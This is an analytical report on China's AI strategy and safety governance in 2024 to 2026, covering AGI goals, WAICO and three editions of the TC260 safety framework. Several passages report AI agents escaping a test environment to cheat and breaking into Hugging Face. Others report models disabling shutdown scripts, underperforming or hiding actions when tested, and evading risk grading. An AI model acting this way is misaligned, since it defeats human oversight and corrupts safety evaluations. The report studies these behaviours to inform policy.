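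Other organisations did similar work without using the term. Qian describes a system at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, that fed records of its agents' work straight back into training. The laboratory reported that the system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, announced in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian warns that foreign analysts who search for words such as "AGI" will miss such work, because automating programming is useful to a company whatever it believes about AGI.

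By November 2026 companies were more open about recursive self-improvement. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Tencent's chief AI scientist calling it "a very plain idea". *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026) reports that Z.ai's founder, Tang, went further, calling it a critical path to AGI that would also create new risks for human oversight.

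The LessWrong post also suggests that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Asia Society similarly found that developers at Shanghai's AI conference in July defined AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work". Someone who expects AI to match a very capable worker has less reason to fear losing a race, or losing control, than someone who expects it to far surpass any person. One exception is Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who said in 2025 that AGI was certain and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

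### General AI through robots

Many American developers expect AI to automate programming first, then AI research, and then to improve very quickly. Qian finds that many Chinese scientists and company leaders expect general intelligence to require experience of the physical world. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, describes the process as a closed loop. Developers first build a "brain" that understands language and images, then give it a world model, which predicts how its surroundings will respond to an action, and finally hands and feet. The robot acts, and the brain learns from the results before the robot acts again.

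Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who began work on embodied AI in the 1980s, expects three stages in which language models interact with people, then agents interact with the virtual world, and finally robots interact with the physical world. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also puts physical interaction last. Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo on AI in April 2025, holds a similar view, according to Qian. He thinks AGI requires a machine that not only processes data but also senses its surroundings, including people, and adjusts its behaviour to them.

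The physical world can supply data that the internet lacks, and text records only what people have already expressed. Learning from the physical world also suits China, which has many factories and robot makers but too few advanced chips. Qian thinks the chip shortage and sincere belief have probably both shaped the theory. She makes the same point about Americans, who have plenty of chips and expect chips to decide the outcome.

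There is no Chinese consensus on embodied AI. Liang lists robots last and regards world models as peripheral to DeepSeek's work. Zhipu spends mostly on programming and agents, despite Zhang Peng's remarks about hands and feet. Andrew Yao considers embodied AI crucial but expects large language models to remain the foundation.

If general AI does need bodies, progress should be slower. A software company can run thousands of copies of a programming agent overnight, but a robot has to pick up real objects, and each additional robot has to be manufactured. Qian calls the Chinese loop "far slower to close" than the American one. Slower progress would give engineers and regulators more time to notice and correct a dangerous tendency.

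Some other risks would grow. A government that watches for AGI by counting chips in large data centres might overlook a system learning in thousands of workshops, and export controls on chips would delay it less. By the time such a system became dangerous, it would already control machines, and switching it off might mean stopping factories and hospital services. The Wuhan project adds a political danger, because its developers want AI to learn from a whole city's daily life and list monitoring the movement of the population among the simulator's uses. They also intend to build the Party's values into the AI from the start, but have not shown that those values would survive years of learning.

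A slow route to AGI through robots also gives little reassurance if AGI comes from software first. The same companies are automating their programming, and Qian's scientists could be wrong about what intelligence requires.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The latest published estimate of the gap is about half a year. VandeHei (2026) gave it on 24 September 2026 in *Inside China's mind on AI* as the consensus opinion of most of the experts his outlet, Axios, talks to. He concedes that there is no "rock-solid" way to measure the gap and that every new model changes the estimate.

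Other estimates from 2026 vary. In January Tang Jie told a summit in Beijing that the gap with American models "may not have narrowed", according to Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. In April Chan put the gap at "several months or more" based on industry benchmarks, but gave no calculation. According to the leaked minutes from May, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and hoped to cut that to three to six months.

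DeepSeek's estimate may be longer because it covers only one company, while VandeHei compares the best Chinese models with the best American ones. Liang was also explaining to investors why he needed their money, and a large gap supported his case. To measure the gap properly, one would record when an American model first reached each score on a set of tests, then count the months until a Chinese model matched it. Even that would miss any stronger models that developers had not released.

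### Five tests of intent

**Official statements** show interest in AGI, but not a race. The translation "general-purpose AI" has been harder to defend since March 2026. Qian notes that the Five-Year Plan lists general AI separately from general-purpose large models, so the drafters apparently meant something more ambitious. But the plan only calls for "exploring" it. The strongest race language comes from less senior figures. Gao Wen, a laboratory head who had once briefed Xi, wrote in *People's Daily* in February 2025 that AI was a "commanding height in great power competition". Public statements are also the easiest evidence to misread, because scientists who want money for AGI research often present it as part of AI Plus.

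**State money** goes mostly to things other than AGI. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year, which ChinaTalk's believer cites as proof of commitment. The bank spread it over chips, data, robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. Embodied AI is a main target of a newer $138 billion national venture fund, according to Chan, and this could help efforts to reach AGI through robots. The state fund's investment in DeepSeek is the most direct support for a company that openly seeks AGI. That investment is a real change since early 2025, but Liang put in more than any other investor.

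The claim that China is racing to AGI is weakest on **compute**. In May 2026, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. American companies were installing hundreds of thousands at a time. Liang said that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all its new money on computing. Zhipu runs more than 100,000 Chinese accelerators, but it uses them to serve customers.

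How China allocates its scarce chips is better evidence of whether it wants AGI than the shortage itself, since a country could want AGI and still lack chips. Huawei allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its newest AI chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. A government determined to reach AGI first would probably have sent more to the laboratory most devoted to AGI. Liang offered another explanation, that DeepSeek needed Huawei's chips less because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

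**Central organisation** exists for chips but not for AGI. Chan compares the semiconductor effort to the Manhattan Project, with Huawei coordinating chip factories and equipment makers across the country. Those who believe China is racing to AGI can answer that a state that wanted AGI would start with chips, but a state would also pursue chips for ordinary economic and military reasons. Model developers have no such coordination. Liang complained to his investors that China has far too many companies building foundation models and spreads its resources thinly, while the United States has perhaps three.

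**Company conduct** is the best evidence for the view that China is racing to AGI. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot name AGI as a goal, Zhipu has told its shareholders that it will spend on self-improvement, and DeepSeek raised outside capital after an American advance. But these companies also behave like followers. DeepSeek gives away its models, and Liang seems to assume that AGI itself will be open. A company that thought the first AGI would decide everything would have good reason to keep its best work secret.

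In early 2025 ChinaTalk said two developments would persuade it that China was racing to AGI: a radical concentration of resources by the state or major investors, and a change of tone in public statements. By late 2026 the tone had changed, especially among companies, but resources were still scattered. An order to pool chips and researchers in one or two laboratories would be the clearest sign that Beijing had decided to race.

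## July 2026: an AI breaks out of a test and Xi calls for human control

Xi Jinping called for human control of AI in a speech to foreign leaders and officials on 17 July 2026, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. By then, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July and announced it the next day, so Xi was not responding to the escape. A week after the speech, a commentator on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, linked his call to the escape.

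### Xi's questions and proposals

Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, put four questions to the world. He asked how people can get along with "thinking machines", how to keep decisions secure when algorithms take part in them, how rules can adapt to new ethical problems, and how AI can serve everyone while the gap between countries widens. The first question comes closest to general AI, but none of the questions or the proposals that followed mentions AGI or superintelligence. Xi proposed that countries should:

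- encourage open source and put AI to use in all industries;
- take the risks seriously and keep AI "secure and controllable";
- protect the diversity of cultures, and shape AI's values with "humanity's common values";
- agree early on a common framework of rules, with an important role for the United Nations, and help poorer countries develop their AI.

Xi's stated concern in the third proposal was that AI could erode the cultures of particular countries, which even a perfectly obedient foreign chatbot could do. An AI safety researcher might mistake the proposal for a call to align AI with human values.

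In the second proposal, Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the same mechanisms he had listed for the Politburo in April 2025, and said that countries must "ensure that AI is always under human control". The phrase was in the government's 2023 initiative but not in Xi's speech announcing it. Because Xi said it himself in Shanghai, it now has the highest political rank a Chinese statement on AI can have.

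In the next sentence he called on countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI and to oppose putting one country's security above that of others. The official English version links the two sentences with "In the meantime", which makes the second demand sound temporary. The Chinese version on the *Qiushi* website uses 同时, which here means "at the same time".

Xi named no country, but Washington cites national security to justify its chip controls. By July the controls had reached beyond chips. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, Veronika Blablová mentions a brief period of American export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models.

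Both sentences are in the proposal on risk, so Xi was presenting American restrictions as a safety problem alongside AI that escapes human control. His reasoning seems to be that AI's dangers cross borders, so countries need common security, and a government that withholds technology for its own security undermines the cooperation needed to control AI. An American official could reply that the restrictions are a safety measure because they keep the most capable systems away from a rival's military.

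A government that endorses Xi's whole proposal endorses both demands, although he did not make either a condition of the other or threaten to do less about control if the restrictions stayed. The United States could hardly endorse it without contradicting its own policy, and if it refuses, Beijing can portray it as the country that rejected human control of AI.

Xi also sounded fairly confident about China's progress. He compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability", much as Ding Xuexiang had compared it to a fast car with good brakes. According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), China's core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. In 2017 the State Council set a target of 1 trillion yuan by 2030, so China reached it five years early if officials still count the same industries.

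### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

Xi announced in the speech that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had been founded. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it at the same conference a year earlier, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that promotes cooperation on AI and its governance, and guides AI's development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". It is based in Shanghai and follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but is not part of the UN system.

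Eight more countries joined soon after the ceremony. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the resulting 37 members: 16 in Asia (where it places Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). On 9 November, Xinhua reported, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said there were 38 founding members. According to Beijing Daily, China's legislature had approved the agreement three days earlier, making China the first country to ratify it. Guo said China would now push to get the organization running, so WAICO was still mostly a plan four months after its announcement.

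A Chinese research centre cited by SESEC estimates that the first 37 members cover nearly half the world's land and population. Well over a third of those people live in China, which makes the estimate less impressive than it sounds. Hárs (2026), in *WAICO emerges*, points out that the United States, every EU member, Japan, South Korea and Australia are missing. India also stayed out, although Brazil, Russia and South Africa, its partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies, signed. Hárs suspects that Pakistan's membership put India off. Thailand was not among the first 37 members either, although its prime minister spoke at the opening of the conference.

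As SESEC describes the agreement, a Council of members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups. The organization has three priorities: giving developing countries training and access to technology, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, adds harmonizing technical standards and supporting open source.

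None of these functions would allow WAICO to inspect a laboratory, order a company to withdraw a model or punish a member that broke a promise. It also has no authority over American developers, who make the most capable models. WAICO can therefore do little directly to keep AI under human control, but it could help if it wrote good safety tests and its members refused to buy systems that failed those tests.

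Michael Caster of the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 argues in CEIAS that WAICO can matter without such powers, because bodies that train officials, convene governments and set standards gradually shape what counts as good practice. Members may then promote Chinese ideas in more influential forums, and he fears these will include state control of information. Blablová is less sure that WAICO will do much new. She calls it a "container" for projects China already runs with individual countries, and notes that little is known about its funding. Caster also considers China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far, so the two disagree mainly about what WAICO might become.

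### Aid, open models and influence

Xi promised that over the next five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars, and provide 30 of them with an AI weather-warning system called MAZU. In the same period, China would develop centres for applying AI with the regional organizations of Southeast Asia, the Arab world, Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean, as well as with BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic group that includes China and Russia.

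The training is a small commitment of 1,000 places a year, or fewer than ten per country if China spread them evenly over more than a hundred developing countries. But a good warning system for storms and floods could save lives, whatever Beijing's motives are.

Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for developing countries to have broader access to advanced models and computing power, according to an AI-generated summary by Caixin Global (2026). China can easily provide access to models, because another download of an open-weight model costs its developer almost nothing. Providing computing power is much harder, because China is short of chips itself. In Shanghai, Xi promised no computing power.

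Xinhua says that people have already downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times, though this is a poor guide to the number of users because one company may download the same model repeatedly. UN Secretary-General António Guterres praised China's open-source work at the conference and called open source essential for access. He also said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

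Open models are a public good in a fairly strict sense, because one country's use of a model doesn't limit another's. A Cambodian ministry with a few suitable machines could adapt a Chinese model to the Khmer language, keep its data in the country and continue using the model even if relations with Beijing worsened. It could lose access to an American model overnight if Washington changed its export rules.

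Free models can also bring influence. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, writes in CEIAS that China wants open-weight systems to become the global default, which would take customers from American companies and force down their prices. Engineers who learn on a Chinese model will write software to fit it, and their government may later prefer technical standards that suit that software. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread this way, through infrastructure and models more than through documents. A model trained to satisfy China's content rules may also carry some of their political limits abroad.

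This influence is weaker than the influence from controlling chips. Beijing cannot switch off a model that a foreign government already has, and that government can replace it with a better one from another country. García Herrero also sees a commercial weakness. A company that gives away its weights can hardly charge much for the model, and competition among Chinese developers reduces their profits further. If those companies run out of money, they may stop releasing free models.

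*World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarizes a Chinese institute's analysis, which contrasts an open-source, inclusive path through WAICO with an American path of export controls and exclusive clubs. This account makes China look better by leaving out commercial motives. A developer with fewer chips and a less famous name has good reason to give its models away, because doing so can win users quickly. A fairer test, proposed in an Asia Times opinion article, is whether WAICO's members get the access Beijing has promised them.

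### The escape and the comment on *Qiushi*'s website

OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to find and exploit security flaws. It had reduced their safeguards to see how much they could do and meant to keep them off the internet. They got out anyway and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents did so to cheat on the test. OpenAI called the escape "an unprecedented cyber incident" (FBC News, *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform*, 2026).

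Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later OpenAI's security monitoring detected suspicious activity, and the company began to stop the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts most of the blame on an unreleased research model. The company quarantined the model's weights and delayed some of its training runs. People could stop the agents once they noticed them, so the loss of control was limited and temporary. But for several days the agents had taken dangerous actions that, in OpenAI's words, "no human directed".

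*Qiushi*'s website published its commentary on 24 July, titled roughly "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?" The byline is Zhong Yan, possibly a pen name. A signed comment on the website carries far less authority than Xi's speech, and less than an essay in the magazine, which published a warning about human survival in November. The commentary is blunter than the speech. Zhong begins by saying that what people had long worried about had finally happened, and compares the agents to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers.

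Zhong's best argument is that an AI agent's actions as a whole may be unsafe even if every sentence it produces is safe, because it can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a route its designers never imagined. Zhong does not apply this argument to China's own rules. Those rules test generative AI services mainly on their answers, so an agent could pass every question in a developer's test bank and still break into a computer.

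Zhong cites Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton as people who think loss of control is a real danger. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, put the chance of complete loss of control at 10 to 20%. Zhong also cites Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who disagrees and thinks people project their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong sides with Hinton and Musk, writing that more and more people see the risk as "real" (真实存在) and no longer as science fiction.

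He then blames American policy. He says the European Union regulates so strictly that it hinders innovation, while the United States follows the market and pays too little attention to safety, and he cites OpenAI's escaped agents as his example. The criticism has some merit, because the models were running with reduced safeguards and no regulator had made OpenAI prove beforehand that it could contain them.

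But one accident is weak evidence against a system of regulation, and China's rules might not have prevented it. The July 2023 measures on generative AI exempt systems that a developer has not offered to the public, and the main model responsible for the OpenAI accident was a research model in an internal test. To support his claim, Zhong would have to name a Chinese rule that governs such tests, and he does not. His facts about the accident also come from OpenAI's own disclosure, which he counts as the good news in the story. Regulators in any country will need companies to disclose such accidents.

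Zhong says the answer is "by no means" (决不是) to refuse to develop and use AI. He wants governance to speed up while development continues, and asks leading companies everywhere to proceed prudently. For agents, he recommends clear limits on what they may decide and records that let people trace what they did. These precautions are sensible, but by rejecting only the extreme position of refusing AI altogether, Zhong avoids the harder question of whether developers should stop training a particular model until they can contain it. OpenAI took a small step of that kind when it delayed its training runs.

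He closes with Xi's line against overstretching national security. He thus uses an accident at an American company as part of an argument against American restrictions on China.

### Does openness make AI safer?

Xi and Zhong each recommend both open source and human control, but neither discusses how one affects the other. The first argument for openness is that anyone with suitable machines can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, examine its internal workings and repeat another team's experiment on the same version. With a closed model, outsiders depend on the access the company grants, and the company can change the model between tests. Openness also prevents knowledge about the behavior of capable AI from being confined to a few companies.

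However, inspection can miss a dangerous tendency. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and researchers can't yet reliably detect such a tendency from them. Testers may also miss it if it appears only in rare situations.

Publishing a model's weights helps researchers find faults, but the bigger difficulty is that nobody can then fix them in every copy. The developer can release a corrected version, but the old copies still work and users can keep them. Users can also train a copy further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Other protections, such as monitoring and blocking abusive accounts, run on the developer's servers and do not come with the download. Blablová cites studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones.

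After the July accident, OpenAI could quarantine its research model because the company held the weights. If thousands of people had already downloaded them, OpenAI could have shut down its own copies and warned everyone else, but the other copies would have kept the same abilities. OpenAI expects many other models, "including open-source ones", to reach comparable capabilities soon. It competes with those models and may gain from making them sound dangerous, but the forecast is plausible if the best Chinese models are only about half a year behind.

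Chinese officials use "controllable" to mean both free of foreign dependence and under human direction, and these two meanings conflict over open models. A country that fears a foreign embargo has more control over an open model than a closed one, because no other government can take it away. But a dangerous open model is harder to stop, because nobody can reach all the copies. The risk of an embargo matters more when models can do little harm, but being able to stop them becomes more important as they become able to break into computers without human direction.

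A government could limit the danger without giving up open source. It could require outside tests before release, or stop developers from releasing the weights of models above a certain level of hacking ability until others have had time to strengthen their defences. China has left room for such rules. Beijing Review's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting* (2026) encourages open-source development "in a responsible manner". In the same sentence, it calls on governments to respect companies' own choices, and its passage on open source sets no ability threshold above which developers should keep weights private.

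## 2024 to 2026: three versions of the official safety framework

The first edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 released in September 2024, described how people might lose control of AI. This was almost two years before Xi's speech in Shanghai. TC260 rewrote the description in September 2025 and again in September 2026. Xinhua presents the series as a way of carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi announced in 2023. All three editions follow the same basic plan, with risks first, then technical remedies, then ways of managing AI, so the changes are easy to trace.

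### From a possibility to reported incidents

In the first edition, TC260 said it could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. This summary comes from *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Copying matters because switching off the original would not stop copies on other machines. Self-awareness differs from the other items because an AI could do all of them without it.

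The committee attributed this scenario only to the rapid development of AI. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) highlighted the passage in the week the framework appeared, but the passage was a small part of the framework. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) reproduces the list of risks, in which uncontrollable AI comes directly after challenges to the traditional social order and is described in its heading as a danger "in the future".

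According to the Reuters report, TC260 added in the second edition that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it gathered resources, copied itself and sought power. A leap would leave much less time to react. Testers can notice a dangerous model while it is still weak if its abilities grow slowly, but after a sudden jump, last month's test results are little help in judging this month's model. TC260 did not explain what would produce the leap.

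The second edition also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the Cyberspace Administration's website later said the principle was meant to guard against dangers to human survival and development, and referred to AI "breaking loose". The commentary plainly used *shikong* ("loss of control"), a loose word in official Chinese, in its strong sense. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) adds that TC260 called for more agreement on tackling loss of control together.

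In the third edition, TC260 moved from what AI might do to what it had reportedly done. A box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour" describes three kinds of incident:

- some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by altering or disabling the shutdown script;
- some models, on detecting that they were in a test, performed worse than they could or concealed what they had done, to get a better verdict;
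- models trying to raise their test scores broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems.

TC260 attributes all this to industry reports and names no company or model. The last item matches the OpenAI escape of July 2026. The other two are harder to assess without names, because researchers often design tests to provoke such behaviour, and a model that disables a script in a contrived test might never do so in an office. TC260 says the incidents raise new problems for operating AI under control, for interrupting it, and for the validity of safety tests, a conclusion that holds even if such incidents are rare.

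TC260 lists these incidents under model safety, alongside made-up answers and malicious instructions hidden in prompts. It still lists the wider danger to society of AI escaping human control under "derivative" risks, along with harm to social structures and ethics. By 2026, the framework therefore treated part of what had been a remote ethical question in 2024 as a technical fault that engineers can be asked to fix.

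In the preface, TC260 also suggests a possible cause of the leap it had imagined a year earlier. It says AI has already shown a "self-accelerating" trend (自加速态势), in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves, and that people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what they can foresee and control. This is a bolder claim than Tang Jie's, who described Zhipu as still far from recursive self-improvement. TC260 gives no evidence for the trend in the preface, and it asks there for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕), which does not commit anyone to slowing a training run.

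| Edition | What may happen | Cause | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | A future AI gathers resources, copies itself and competes with people for control | Rapid progress | Take their share of responsibility for safety; possible special rules for the most capable systems |
| 2.0, September 2025 | The same, but suddenly | An unexpected leap in intelligence | Match safeguards to graded risks; be able to return to an earlier version |
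| 3.0, September 2026 | Models already resist shutdown, mislead testers and break out of tests; progress may outrun human control | Poor alignment, pursuit of a task by forbidden means, self-improvement | Build safety into every stage from design to retirement; test repeatedly; find, trace and handle faults |

### How the risks are graded

DLA Piper observed in 2024 that TC260 had sorted risks by type but not ranked them by severity, unlike the European Union's AI Act, which puts AI systems into four levels with different duties. The first edition only proposed that future rules might apply to systems whose computing and reasoning abilities passed a threshold, which TC260 did not set.

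The second edition introduced grading, with five levels of risk and three criteria, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The criteria in the third edition are the situation in which people use the AI, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. The grader considers all three and then chooses safeguards to match. Suppose a city runs its trains with the same language model that a website uses to suggest recipes. The model is equally intelligent in both places, but the railway would get a much higher grade because a mistake there could kill people and would affect millions of passengers.

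Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, defended this approach in an interview with state television that China Daily published in part. He thinks there is no fixed balance between safety and innovation, and that developers should take stronger measures when they discover a higher risk as they work and can relax them when the risk is lower. He also argues that safety doesn't stifle innovation, because unsafe innovation can be destructive.

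Grading works well for ordinary products, and it spares a small company with a harmless chatbot from rules meant for a power grid. It suits the most advanced models less well, partly because a research model inside a laboratory has no customers and no field of use, so it would score low on two of the three criteria. The main model in the OpenAI escape was a research model like this. A grader could correct for the low scores by weighting intelligence heavily, but would then need a way to measure it.

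The other difficulty is that Wen's approach depends on discovering how high a risk is, and TC260 reports in the third edition that some models perform below their ability when they detect a test. A model that hid a high-risk ability in this way could receive a low risk grade and weak safeguards. Repeated tests in realistic conditions would help, but only if the model could not distinguish them from real work.

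A draft standard would put grading into practice. China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* says the draft covers physical safety, influence on what people think, and ethical harm, as well as conventional cybersecurity. The draft follows a guide to general principles that TC260 published in January 2026. As its title indicates, it classifies applications of AI, where most harm happens today. It is unclear how it would treat a research model that has not been released.

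### Agents, robots and the duties of developers

TC260 added a separate annex on AI agents in the third edition. The annex is nine pages long in Chinese, three times the length of the one on grading. According to Wen, agents received this attention because, since late 2025, large models had begun to carry out tasks as well as answer questions, with effects outside the computer.

The main text lists four weak points in an agent. The first is identity and permission, as when an agent that needs to read one folder receives the right to delete all of them. An agent may also misunderstand what its user wants or drift from the goal as it plans. Its tools can mislead it, for instance if an attacker tampers with a search service's results. Finally, its memory can leak private data or store a false "fact" that distorts later decisions.

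Many of these faults begin with an attacker or a careless administrator, and security engineers would recognise most of them. TC260 describes a less familiar risk only in its passage on cyberattacks. An agent with a legitimate task may break rules to complete it, form the intention to attack by itself and carry out the attack, even if no person intends harm. TC260 warns that in a severe case this could cause a widespread security incident without warning.

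The committee now explains the principle of preventing loss of control by first asking for better prevention of "prominent risks such as agents' behaviour going out of control" (智能体行为失控), and then repeating the demand that AI always remain under human control. This gives *shikong* (loss of control) a more practical meaning than it had in 2024, since an engineer can log what an agent does and cut off its access, but cannot do much about an AI that seeks power at some unknown date. The change could also make officials complacent, because a rule that prevents many small accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, may do nothing about a more capable system that hides its intentions.

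TC260 also lists risks from robots separately, including sensors that give a machine wrong information, faulty decisions that injure people, and users who become emotionally dependent on a lifelike device. It also describes how failures can spread through a fleet of vehicles or a production line when one machine goes out of control and the others react to it.

China Central Television reported in September 2026 that developers should build safety into every stage of a product's life, from design and development to launch, operation and withdrawal. It said they should also improve their internal management and emergency procedures so that they can detect, locate and deal with problems. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write the third edition, described three layers of checks: the company assesses itself, a third party verifies the result, and the regulator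 reviews or samples the work.

The guidance for people who build models and algorithms takes up about two pages of the Chinese text, and the guidance for people who access and use AI about four. Length is a crude measure of importance, but the proportion fits a framework concerned mostly with AI in use. The second edition contained some more technical measures, including, according to Geopolitechs, version rollback, which means returning to an earlier model when a new one has problems. Rollback works well for a faulty service on the developer's own servers, but it cannot undo a break-in that has already happened or affect a copy on someone else's machine.

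Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technical support centre, has conceded that the testing isn't ready. His centre helped to write the framework. He told China Central Television that regular professional tests were urgently needed to check for contaminated training data and hidden back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safeguards. Bloomberg Intelligence counts nearly 1,000 large language models in China, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Even if only a few dozen could do serious harm, testing each new version properly would require many more skilled testers than a system that mainly checks chatbots' answers does.

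### Innovation and export controls in a safety document

TC260 also wrote competitive aims into the same text, calling AI innovation the "first priority" and asking regulators to be tolerant toward research and new uses. It recommends, for example, regulatory sandboxes, in which officials let companies try out products under supervision and forgive some mistakes. But it also calls for prompt action against risks to national security and human survival, and for researchers to study common rules for catastrophic AI risks.

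These principles are defensible. A company might well be forgiven for a clumsy customer-service agent but not for a model that attacks other computers. The principles are less helpful for judging a system that is both promising and possibly dangerous.

TC260's list of AI's own "inherent" safety risks includes foreign export controls, alongside stolen model weights and flaws in the software that runs AI. TC260 writes that individual countries use technological monopolies and export controls to obstruct development and "maliciously" block the global supply chain, which could cut off chips, software, tools and services. The passage names no country, but the United States is the obvious target. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* already contained a very similar passage.

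TC260 can list the controls as a safety risk because *anquan* includes the security of the nation's supplies. The listing also makes some technical sense, since patients might suffer if a hospital depended on a foreign program and the supplier stopped sending security updates. But most of the controls are on AI chips. Losing access to those chips makes China's AI weaker or more expensive without making it more likely to escape control, and might even give engineers longer to find faults.

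When a Chinese official says that China takes the risks in the third edition seriously, those risks include both a model that resists shutdown and an American embargo on chips. China could therefore reduce the total risk on TC260's list by buying more chips and training a larger model at home.

TC260 criticises open-weight models, even though several leading Chinese developers specialise in them. It says that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that nobody can update or repair every copy. It criticises closed models too, because their makers design the safeguards alone and outsiders have trouble auditing them.

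However, the remedy seems to apply mainly to users. In the fuller version of Wen's interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the presenter says the third edition sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models and lists forbidden acts. A ban can deter law-abiding companies in China, but it will not deter criminals, and foreign users of Chinese models may never hear of it.

### What binds a developer

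None of the three editions is law. Geopolitechs called the first a "toolbox", and in the interview printed in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen calls the third a ruler (尺子) that regulators can measure a company against. A prudent company will therefore pay attention to it, particularly if it needs a regulator's approval for something else. But regulators may choose not to use it, so it is a weak constraint on a company that sees a rival pulling ahead.

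The government's guidelines on agents come from more powerful bodies. On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the planning agency NDRC and the industry ministry jointly issued "implementation opinions" on agents, as Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* reports. Their title refers to both "standardized application" and "innovative development". Geopolitechs considers them important because China had not previously treated agents separately from the underlying models. Opinions of this kind explain policy to officials and industry, but they have less force than "measures", such as those on generative AI, which impose duties and penalties.

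According to the Reuters report, the guidelines require developers to get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent. For example, if an agent meant to sort a company's invoices tries to make itself an administrator, the developer's monitoring should notice the attempt, a person or program should step in, the system should refuse the new rights, and someone should reverse whatever the agent had already changed. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the dangers, along with data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and flaws in the system.

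They also say that users should keep the final decision over what an agent does on its own. This is easy when an agent proposes one bank transfer, but harder when it takes thousands of small steps in an hour. A user who must approve each step gains little from having an agent, while approving them all at once leaves the user with little control. Developers could make agents ask for approval only before risky steps, but the software would then have to recognise which steps are risky.

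Several groups are trying to make such general demands testable. A Chinese standards body published a 90-page report on AI agents that describes 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. An industry pact followed on 4 November 2026 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. It covers trust between agents, their ability to work together, security and users' rights. DoNews (2026) states that the pact is not binding.

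Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists the subjects of China's binding AI rules as algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI, labels, ethics and services that imitate people. The list doesn't include a model's ability to act alone or to break into computers. Regulators add a subject when a new technology or use becomes a problem, which lets them act fast and write very specific rules. The rule on AI companions, for example, forbids virtual romantic partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14.

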